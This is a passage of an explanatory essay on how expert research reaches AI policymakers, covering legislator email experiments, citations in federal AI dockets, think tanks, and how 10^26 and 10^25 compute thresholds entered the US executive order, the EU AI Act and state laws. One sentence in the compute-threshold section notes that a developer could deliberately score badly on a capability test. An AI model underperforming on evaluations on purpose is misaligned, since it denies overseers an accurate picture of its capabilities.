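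| Findings are clear and well supported | Met, often by several randomised trials | Mostly unmet |
| Findings don't threaten strong interests | Met | Unmet for any rule that imposes real costs on developers |
| Findings arrive in time, and officials understand them | Met, because the researchers arranged it | Varies from one bill to the next |

Clear findings will be hard to produce for AI policy. Researchers can learn whether a reminder letter works because thousands of people receive one and each either pays or doesn't. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the worst harms that legislators worry about are rare or have not yet happened. So a researcher can't tell a committee that a 15-day deadline for incident reports prevents 12% more accidents than a 30-day deadline. Even the choice between compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP depends on judgments about which models are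 dangerous.

None of the Brazilian and city trials tested a measure that a powerful group wanted to stop, so they offer no evidence about how much research matters when there is strong opposition. It could have no effect in such a fight, or it could matter when the two sides are evenly matched. The effect of evidence may also depend on who receives it. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, sent research on behavioural health to US state legislators and found that adding economic evidence and local data affected legislators' engagement differently depending on their party. An average over all legislators could hide a gain in one party and a loss in the other.

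Some AI policy decisions are much like the one the Brazilian mayors faced, such as a city's decision about what to ask AI vendors before buying their software. A well-delivered briefing with a template attached might change that decision in a few percent of the cities that receive it. Any single report probably has a much smaller effect on whether a major AI statute passes.

Research has a better chance of changing a clause in a bill than of getting a new bill introduced and passed. A new bill is like a new mailing, because somebody with power has to make it a priority. Changing a clause in a bill that is already moving is more like rewording a letter that will go out anyway. The comparison is loose, since lobbyists fight over clauses but not over the wording of parking notices. Still, it suggests that research has its best chance where officials already have a process for considering it,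 such as the yearly review of the frontier-model definition under California's SB 53. A paper on where to set the threshold probably has better prospects there than a paper proposing a new agency.

### Would a new field be different?

These results may understate how much research can influence AI policy. City officials have sent letters to residents for decades and have firm ideas about what works, but a legislator new to AI may have no existing view on compute thresholds that a report would have to change, and party leaders may not have supplied one.

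The model that DellaVigna and colleagues use to describe officials' beliefs makes this precise. An official starts with a best guess about the effect of a measure, and σ₀ stands for how uncertain that guess is. A study then produces an estimate with its own uncertainty, σₛ. A rational official's new belief is a weighted average of the guess and the study's estimate, in which the study receives the weight

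w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₛ²)

When the researchers fitted the model to the city trials, they found that officials were already quite certain of their beliefs and gave the median trial a weight of only about 0.13. (A version of the model in which officials ignored the results altogether fitted the data even better.) If officials had started out three times as uncertain, they would have given the same trial a weight of about 0.57. A study could therefore be more than four times as influential when officials are new to a subject.

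However, the weight depends on the ratio of the two uncertainties. If the evidence about an AI rule is also three times as uncertain as the evidence about a letter, the weight falls back to 0.13. The difference in uncertainty could easily be larger, because the effects of frontier regulation are very hard to measure. A rational legislator with no opinion about AI should then remain fairly unsure after reading a report.

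Real officials may not be so careful. The Brazilian officials paid too little attention to sample size, and legislators may likewise give too much weight to thin evidence about AI. Research would then be influential in a new field partly because its readers could not judge it. But legislators would also give too much weight to claims from everyone else who briefs them, including AI companies and their lobbyists. An academic report might therefore have more influence on AI policy than on tax policy, but no more influence relative to these other sources.

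Inertia also weakens the argument. The city results suggest that officials often fail to act on findings they already accept, because nobody has the time or the instructions to start something new. A new field has few established programmes where officials could apply a finding, even if their prior beliefs are weak. Novelty probably makes legislators easier to persuade but governments slower to act. The trials can't show which effect is larger, or how long legislators will stay undecided, since positions tend to harden once parties and donors take an interest.

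All of this assumes that legislators look at research on AI. Researchers have tested this assumption in a field experiment with US state legislators.

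## What expert material reaches the people who make AI policy?

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021. They sent three types of email at random, each in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. Some emails offered expert information, with a link to a fact sheet. Others told a story, for example about competition between the United States and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar that December.

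Emails with expert information got 28% more engagement than the control email, and emails with stories got 34% more. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories worked better. Engagement meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar.

Both figures are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices in the control group responded. If 10% did, expert information produced one extra response for about every 36 emails. If 2% did, it took nearly 180 emails to produce one. In the Brazilian experiment, one extra town changed its policy for about every 25 invitations.

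Engagement is also at most a passed hoop test, meaning that it leaves open the possibility that the material influenced a vote but doesn't confirm it. An aide may have clicked out of curiosity, and a legislator may have sat through the webinar and disagreed with all of it.

The 28% also doesn't isolate the appeal of expertise, because the control email gave legislators nothing to read about AI except the sender's website. The other emails may have done better simply because they offered something more interesting to click on. The result for stories is consistent with this. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, from Penn State, describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each involving 5,946 to 11,212 emails, in which personal stories seemed to help. Those emails went to legislators who had already championed the issue, whereas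 the AI emails went to everyone.

The same think tank sent the facts and the stories, so the experiment compared two ways for an expert organisation to write to a legislator. It didn't compare experts with anybody else, so neither result shows that legislators favour other sources over experts. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation that includes the email experiment, Schiff (2022) concludes that experts mostly set the early American agenda on AI and that the public had little part in it.

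Offices in states with little experience of AI policy engaged more, which fits the suggestion that newcomers to a subject are easier to reach. Offices in more professional legislatures, which have longer sessions and more staff, also engaged more. This leaves a gap, because a legislature that meets for a month a year probably needs outside information most but has the fewest people to read it.

The emails also went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few lobbyists were writing to state legislators about AI. An email about AI now has far more competition. State legislatures passed 345 laws on technology in 2025, according to *Scott Babwah Brennen*, a page from the research centre CSMaP. Legislators may also have become choosier about whom they listen to. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes deference to nonpartisan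 experts as a feature of the early period of state AI policy.

### What commenters send to federal agencies

Federal agencies ask for evidence openly. An agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also put out requests for information before they have a draft. The public file for each rulemaking or request is called a docket.

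Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 AI dockets from ten federal agencies. They chose only dockets that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments, 10,452 were under two pages long, and individuals had written about four in five of these. Tran and colleagues removed the short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations from these and tested it against about a hundred comments they had annotated by hand.

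The comments contained 26,540 citations that could be classified. Just over half were to websites, a category that includes everything from news articles to companies' technical reports. Research articles made up 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

The table compares commenters with businesses, the largest group, for comments of equal length.

| Who commented | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
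|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | about 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | about 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In absolute terms, a business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a university comment of the same length nearly ten.

Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies describe their own position and leave the legal case to their associations. A regulator who reads both therefore gets a better documented argument from industry than the row for businesses suggests.

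Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over an agency's decisions by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. That seems right for citations, but citations are a poor measure of what a company knows. An AI developer can describe its internal safety tests without citing anything, because nobody else has published on them. It can also attach a long report, and Tran and colleagues left out attachments. So a company could cite the least and still supply the information that an agency finds hardest to get elsewhere.

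Tran and colleagues also use political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between two roles for experts. An issue advocate narrows the choice by arguing for a particular policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of options. Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because their comments draw on many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because theirs rely mostly on websites. This classification is the weakest part of the paper, because a campaign group can cite court rulings, journal articles and government reports in support of one demand. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't record which options a comment endorses.

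The findings on self-citation are more solid. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters, the top 5%, made 54.8% of all self-citations, about 55 each. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. There was no reliable difference in self-citation between the groups, although Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite themselves most, as earlier research on the food industry had found.

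Citing one's own work can be reasonable, because an agency asks for comments partly to hear from people who have studied the question, and they have usually written about it. But an official can be misled by counting ten references as ten independent pieces of evidence when one institute produced most of them.

Tran and colleagues studied what commenters supplied but did not measure what officials did with it, and many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule to compare with the comments. Research is divided on whether agencies change their rules in response to comments.

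### Research before peer review

Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles in these comments. The share did not differ reliably between businesses, universities and the other groups. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, 43.5% of which later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. That proportion will probably rise, because many of the rest are recent.

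Academics who write about AI policy also cite preprints heavily. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers containing the terms "AI" and "policy". They counted the papers that cited at least one preprint from arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. In the United States, the share rose from 3% in 2015 to 50% in 2023, then fell to 38% in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, it rose from 5% to 38% in Europe and from zero to 42% in South Korea.

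A later version of this analysis, by Suh and Daniene Byrne, puts the share of papers citing at least one preprint at 40% in 2024. Tran and colleagues note that this is almost identical to their own 41.9%, but the match is a coincidence, because their figure is the share of research citations that go to preprints. A paper with sixty references counts toward the 40% even if only one of them is a preprint. Tran and colleagues also describe the analysis as covering policy documents, when Suh and colleagues expressly left out government documents.

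The search terms probably inflate the figures too. In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a program chooses its next action, so a search for "AI" and "policy" will also return technical papers that have nothing to do with government, and these routinely cite preprints. The yearly figures given here come from the paper's tables, and some of them differ from those in its text. The rise over the decade is too large for these problems to cast doubt on it, but the exact levels are unreliable.

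People who write about AI policy have good reason to use preprints. According to Suh and colleagues, peer review usually takes six months to two years. A bill can pass or fail in less time, and the AI system a paper tested may no longer be on sale when the review ends. A committee that accepted only reviewed research would read mostly about old models. But a legislative aide has no simple way to tell a careful preprint from a careless one. If anyone checks, it is probably the person who selected the paper and summarised it for the aide.

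### Think tanks and other intermediaries

Most academic papers are not cited in policy documents. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024) covers more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019, and policy documents in the Overton database had cited only 3.9% of them. When a policy document does cite a paper, it usually does so some time after the paper is published.

Murat and colleagues found that 7.4% of government documents in Overton cited another policy document, while 4.7% cited scholarship. The preference was especially clear in law and politics. A researcher's findings may therefore be more likely to reach a government through someone else's report than through the original paper.

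In the United States, the reports that bring research to policymakers often come from think tanks. Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, gathered about 2 million American policy documents published between 1998 and 2021 and examined 81,163 citations from government bodies to other policy documents. They counted a document as science-based if it cited at least one scientific publication. The science-based documents that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks, while the others came mostly from other government bodies. In Congress, think tanks supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents cited.

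Among the sources that Kim and colleagues compared, which were governments, intergovernmental organisations and think tanks, think tanks are the main outside suppliers of science-based material to Congress. The comparison did not cover company white papers. The result is also partly due to think tanks citing research far more often than governments do, so an official who cites a document with science in it is quite likely to have picked one from a think tank. The data cover every field of policy and end in September 2021, so they are good evidence that Congress depends on think tanks for research in general, but weaker evidence about who supplies research on AI today.

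Committees also favour think tanks on their own side. In the House of Representatives, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher when Democrats controlled the chamber, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. In the Senate, the odds for left-leaning think tanks were nearly 40% higher under Democratic control, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning ones. The differences are moderate, and committees still cited the other side's work. But this preference makes it harder to tell direct use from legitimating use, because a committee that relies on think tanks on its own side will receive fewer unwelcome findings.

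Think tanks are more divided than the committees. Left-leaning think tanks cited each other roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited each other more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division was smaller where both the citing and the cited document drew on scientific papers, mainly because both sides then cited more organisations with no clear ideology, such as RAND, rather than each other. Kim and colleagues could not establish whether science reduces the division or people cite more science on subjects that divide them less.

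For AI in particular, intergovernmental organisations seem to be important intermediaries. *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly 10,000 policy documents about AI and over 1.6 million links between these documents and research articles. It sorts the links into four types of pathway, according to whether the research has a direct or indirect influence and whether there is a reinforcement effect. Influence is direct, for example, when a policy document cites the article itself, and indirect when it cites another policy document that drew on the article. Reinforcement presumably means that additional citations strengthen the same connection. Indirect influence was an important mechanism, and it often ran through intergovernmental organisations.

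The 1.6 million links average about 160 per document, while the average document in Overton has fewer than two scholarly references. Either many of the links are indirect or these AI documents have unusually long reference lists. Either way, the documents don't resemble a typical bill or agency memo, so the pathways probably describe strategy papers and international reports better than legislation.

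When a paper reaches governments through another organisation's report, citations to the paper can miss almost all of its influence. Suppose that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, bases one chapter of a report on a single paper about AI incidents, and five national ministries then cite the report in their own strategies. The paper has one policy citation, from the OECD, and none from any government. If the ministries adopted the chapter's definition of an incident, the paper may have shaped five national policies, but citations to the paper would not show this. The OECD's staff may also have changed the definition, in which case the ministries adopted one that was not in the paper.

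Intermediaries also narrow the range of people whose work gets through. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) linked 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) to their authors. According to a newer abstract posted by The Living Library, between 0.7% and 4.4% of the authors, depending on the field, typically accounted for 30% of the cited papers. Many of these scientists wrote papers together and sat on the same advisory bodies. They may be cited because they are the leading experts, but sitting on an advisory body also helps scientists get their papers into its reports, and citation counts can't separate the two explanations.

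The research cited in policy documents also comes from a narrow range of places. In a study of over 1.2 million documents, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026) found that governments mostly cite sources from the Global North (*Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*). *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) identified the United States as a central hub for the research that AI policy documents cite. Cao and colleagues found that American articles supported policymaking at home and abroad, while articles from EU countries mainly served the EU itself and intergovernmental organisations. Overton covers English-language documents better than others, which probably exaggerates this pattern but seems unlikely to have created it.

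### Access in person

Documents are the easiest expert material to study because governments publish so many of them. Industry's advantage is likely largest in conversations, which are much harder to study. Anyone can send a comment to a federal agency, but a meeting requires an invitation and usually somebody whose job is to ask for one. Although businesses look like the weaker suppliers of evidence in their data, Tran and colleagues say the AI industry has an "enormous advantage" over other groups in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony.

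This may also explain why business comments cite so few sources. A company that can explain its position to senior officials in person has less need to document it in a public comment, while a university group that cannot get those meetings has to put its whole case in the comment. If so, some comments may have more citations partly because their authors have less access to officials. Tran and colleagues had no data on meetings, so they could not test this.

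State legislators seem to hear mostly from people with something to gain. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes a familiar pattern in which industry lobbyists explain why regulation would be harmful, advocacy groups warn of risks, and legislators try to make sense of competing claims. Kshirsagar was announcing a series of meetings at Princeton University that would give legislators and their staff a neutral place to learn about AI, so he had a reason to stress the need for one. Still, the description fits the incentives, since a company facing a costly rule can afford to send someone to the state capitol every week and few research centres can.

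There is some experimental evidence that expert briefings can change what legislators do. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer discusses a field experiment in which he briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor those bills, or publicly add their names in support. Cosponsoring takes little effort and changes no law, but it is a political act, so it is better evidence of influence than a click on a fact sheet. Zelizer's briefings also covered bills already before the legislators, who could use the information immediately, whereas the AI emails were not tied to a particular decision.

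That result does not suggest that only neutral briefers have this effect. If a lobbyist's briefing works about as well as a researcher's, the side that gives more briefings will gain more cosponsors, whatever the quality of its evidence.

Zelizer also found that legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed changed their behaviour. The same Niskanen Center page describes Christian Fong's research on members of Congress who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with a member began to vote with that member more often on the new committee's subjects, apparently because they now regarded the member as better informed. One conversation with the right committee member can therefore affect several votes, including those of legislators who never met the expert and may not know where their colleague's view came from.

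## How did compute thresholds get from research papers into law?

Compute thresholds are the best candidate in AI policy for a technical idea that lawmakers used directly. A threshold appears in the legal text as a number, whereas an opinion passed between legislators leaves almost no record. The idea is also too technical for most legislators to have come up with on their own, and governments had little reason to count the operations used to train an AI model until researchers started using that count to compare models. It is harder to establish which analysis led to the thresholds, and why one government chose 10^26 operations and another 10^25.

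### Why researchers wanted to count compute

The case for thresholds begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers increase training compute, along with the training data and the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Small versions could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for near misses. Either way, regulators can only roughly estimate what a model can do from its training compute.

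Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, explained why training compute could be useful even though it is a rough measure. Developers can calculate it before there is a model to test, so precautions against theft can be in place during training. A developer could also deliberately score badly on a test without making the model less capable, but cutting compute generally makes the model worse. Cloud companies that rent out chips might be able to confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares universities and most start-ups.

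Heim wanted the threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, but did not think it should determine which rules apply to a model. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer has to pay for an evaluation. It is worse if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because then nobody has to examine it.

### How to calculate training compute

For a standard language model, a common approximation is

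training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the American one.

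Developers can also estimate this total from the hardware. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) assumes that an H100, then Nvidia's latest AI chip, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, that training achieves 40% of that speed, and that a chip costs $2 an hour. The example model would then need 12.5 million chip-hours, which is 52 days on 10,000 chips, and would cost $25 million. If a developer's two estimates differ widely, a regulator has reason to ask questions.

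Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, added 50% for bugs and failed runs, and concluded that reaching 10^25 operations cost about $10 million and reaching 10^26 cost about $100 million. Lawmakers choosing between the two thresholds are therefore largely deciding how many companies to regulate.

### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, it contained the first compute threshold of this kind to take effect. Two witnesses from RAND, a large American research organisation that does much of its work for the government, had proposed similar ideas to the Senate that year. Matheny (2023), RAND's president, made his proposal in *Artificial Intelligence*, and Alstott (2023), a senior scientist there, made his in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. The table compares their proposals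 with the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

| | Matheny, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | None named | Defense Production Act |
| Size of training run | Over 10^27 "bit operations" | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
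| Size of computing cluster | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips |
| Duty for large training runs | Report them to the government | Protect the model from theft and have it independently assessed | Report the run, the security measures and the safety test results |

The order most closely resembles Matheny's proposal. Both rely on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence and isn't an obvious source of rules for software developers. Six months before the order, Matheny had proposed using the act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. The two thresholds are also similar if a calculation with 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations. Matheny's 10^27 bit operations would then be about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, not far from the order's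 figure.

Alstott's 10^26 figure matches the order's, but Alstott attached different duties to it. The order's figure for computing clusters was about five times Alstott's and fifty times Matheny's. Neither testimony includes the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

There is also direct evidence of RAND's involvement. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the order, including its reporting requirements. Senator Ted Cruz summarised the report in a letter demanding documents from RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In a statement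 quoted in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), the spokesperson said that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. The two sides seem to agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much.

Cruz fiercely opposed the order, and the letter exaggerates in saying that the order adopted all six of Alstott's recommendations. For example, Alstott suggested that the government could hold back a model that failed a safety review, but the order's reporting section only made companies disclose their test results. Critics pointed out that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to AI companies. That funding may be a reason to distrust RAND's advice, but it is irrelevant to whether the advice changed the text.

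RAND's involvement probably changed the text. Its staff took part in the drafting, and the section relied on a legal device that RAND's president had publicly recommended. The White House might have adopted a compute threshold anyway, since other researchers and some AI companies supported one, but it seems less likely that it would have come up with the same reporting scheme on its own. Dated drafts would settle the question, but neither RAND nor the White House has published any.

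The source of the number is less clear. RAND may have supplied it, or RAND and the White House may have taken it from the same discussions. Heim describes a year of conversations about thresholds with governments and think tanks. Alstott's only explanation was that 10^26 was several times the compute used to make any earlier AI system. In April 2024, Heim still knew of no public model that had reached that threshold.

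The 10^26 threshold was a round number high enough to exclude every existing general-purpose model, not a research finding about where danger begins. Under the order, it was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions.

### Where Europe's number came from

The EU reached its compute threshold through negotiations between Parliament, the member states and the Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law. By late October 2023, the three seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules, with the strictest for the most powerful models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, the strictest rules would mainly have affected companies outside Europe, and Parliament gave up its plan to regulate all foundation models.

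According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules in November under pressure from their own AI companies. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The final agreement in December included the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold suited this bargain because it let Parliament keep binding rules for the largest models and let governments tell their own companies that the strictest duties would fall on other companies. Negotiators therefore had a political reason to want a high threshold, regardless of what researchers advised.

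It is not documented who proposed 10^25 or why. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues write only that the number was "likely" meant to capture models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time. The word "likely" suggests that even experts working with the Commission had to infer the reason. The JRC had supported the legislative process since 2020, so its staff may have helped choose the number, but the study's preface doesn't mention any such role.

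Experts soon disagreed about the EU's threshold. On December 9, Hacker (2023) called it too high, because perhaps only GPT-4, Google's Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. Three months later, Clark predicted that it would cover far more companies than the EU expected, since many could afford a $10 million training run. Clark guessed that the French company Mistral had already passed it. These views are compatible, because a threshold can cover very few models when negotiators agree on it and dozens by the time it takes effect.

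Advice about wording did no better. In April 2024, Heim recommended that the EU count "operations" of any kind, as the American order did, so that the rule would still work if developers stopped training with floating-point numbers. The EU formally adopted the Act that June with "floating point operations" still in the text. Negotiators had settled the substance four months before Heim wrote, so the advice did not meet Weiss's condition that findings arrive while officials are still considering the issue.

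### A study that came after the law

The JRC study could not have influenced the original threshold either. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the JRC assembled a pool of 15 outside experts the following month. The pool worked until June 2025 and produced six studies, including the one on compute. By the time that study appeared, the Commission had published guidelines on how the rules for general-purpose models would apply. The Commission could therefore have used the study only to revise, apply or justify the threshold.

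The Commission has not revised the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, because 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought a threshold worked best when it picked out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission could make this change without a new act of Parliament. *Article 51*, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires it to amend the threshold through secondary legislation when technical developments make this necessary.

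Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were also pressing for a higher number, to ease the burden on local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. But in April 2026 it had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold in force on July 27, 2026 was still 10^25, even though the EU had by then amended other parts of the Act. If the Commission does raise the number, it will be hard to tell whether the experts or the French and German governments persuaded it.

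The study is more likely to have affected how the Commission applies the threshold. The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training but does not define exactly what counts. Erben and colleagues drafted guidance on this, and the European Commission's (2025) July guidelines have an annex on the same subject. The JRC states that its experts contributed to the guidelines during the public consultation.

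The guidelines changed during that consultation. The Commission first proposed to treat 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which is a separate question from whether it poses systemic risk. The final version raised this to 10^23 and added a criterion about the kind of output the model produces, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The timing is consistent with the Commission using the experts' advice directly, but companies and campaign groups could also comment in the same consultation. An investigator would need to compare the submissions with successive drafts to separate their effects.

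The Commission seems to have preferred its own approach on one point. Another of the six studies proposed judging whether a modified model counts as new by changes in its behaviour, but the Commission's consultation draft used compute. Pinsent Masons explains that a business would take on the duties for systemic-risk models if its modifications used more than a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

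The study would be a poor justification for the threshold, since it recommends one ten times higher. It could help justify using compute, which Erben and colleagues call the best available proxy for capability before a model is released. But the JRC published it with a warning that it doesn't represent the Commission's position, which would be odd if the report were meant to lend authority.

### Does compute still track capability?

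The main technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take one-sixteenth as many in late 2026, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

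Erben and colleagues reply that the right adjustment depends on the purpose of the rule. A regulator should keep lowering the threshold if the goal is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, but raise it as the leading models grow if the goal is to watch only those. Training compute for notable models rose four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. If this continued, a threshold of 10^26 in late 2023 would have to rise to about 10^28 three years later to keep up with the leading models. The law sets only one threshold, but by then the two purposes would require thresholds more than a thousand times apart.

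The case for a higher threshold has weakened since the study appeared. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 FLOP, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish reported by IT之家. If the Commission had followed the experts' advice in 2025, these models would probably have escaped the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission may simply have been slow, but its inaction kept any of them above 10^25 FLOP in scope. Ignoring expert advice isn't always a mistake, particularly in a field where the experts themselves wrote that they would have advised differently a year earlier.

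Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Newer models gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer when they answer a question, which uses compute after training, or by learning from text that other models generated. CERRE (2025), a European think tank, objects that a compute threshold isn't technologically neutral and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

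These methods also make compute harder to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run and another 3 × 10^24 to generate training text with a different model. Researchers usually count only the main run, which would put the new model below the European threshold. The EU also counts the compute used to generate the text, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that any fixed definition encourages developers to design around it.

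Outside checks on developers' compute figures are also less developed than the original case for thresholds suggests. Cloud companies hold data that could confirm these figures, but regulators may need new laws to obtain it. Finding an undeclared training run is even harder. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, monitoring large clusters, and investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute.

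The usual reply to these objections is that the threshold is only a filter. The EU's version does allow for errors in both directions. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

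Both corrections need staff, however. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. That is more than two people per model if the unit has 15 models to examine, but fewer than one if it has 50, which would leave little time to look for dangerous models below the threshold. This is the best argument for a higher threshold, and it would hold even if compute measured capability perfectly.

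### After the order's repeal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so RAND's contribution to the order was in force for less than fifteen months.

California and New York both wrote the 10^26 threshold into law after the federal rule had ended. The figure was a placeholder from 2023, originally set above every existing model, but by then precedent supported it, so nobody had to justify it again. A drafter could have copied it from the old order or from another bill without reading any research. Each new law also gave the next drafter a better reason to use the same figure, since companies prefer one threshold to several.

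The federal government has since moved away from compute thresholds. Trump's June 2026 order relies on classified benchmarks instead, and creates an early access framework that gives national security agencies a view of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*. The order's aim is similar to that of the 2023 reporting rules. Third Way (2026), a think tank that wants Congress to legislate instead, complained that presidents had made and revoked the rules for frontier models several times since 2023.

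Benchmarks measure capability directly, and keeping the tests hidden makes it harder for developers to train for them. But agencies can run benchmarks only on a model that already exists. The compute threshold in the 2023 order applied earlier, requiring companies to report large training runs while they were still planning them.

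## How did one expert report shape California's frontier AI law?

California's SB 53 is better documented than the White House and EU compute thresholds. The Legislature publishes dated drafts, the expert report came out partway through the bill's passage, and an Assembly committee wrote two long analyses comparing the bill with the report. The senator who wrote SB 53 had also written an earlier bill, before the governor appointed any experts.

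### The veto and the expert panel

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bustamante, writing in the legal newsletter IRIS, reports that the Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, Wiener amended it substantially in August on industry advice, and the Assembly then passed it 48 to 16.

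Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, which seems to mean evidence about how capable AI is becoming and how fast.

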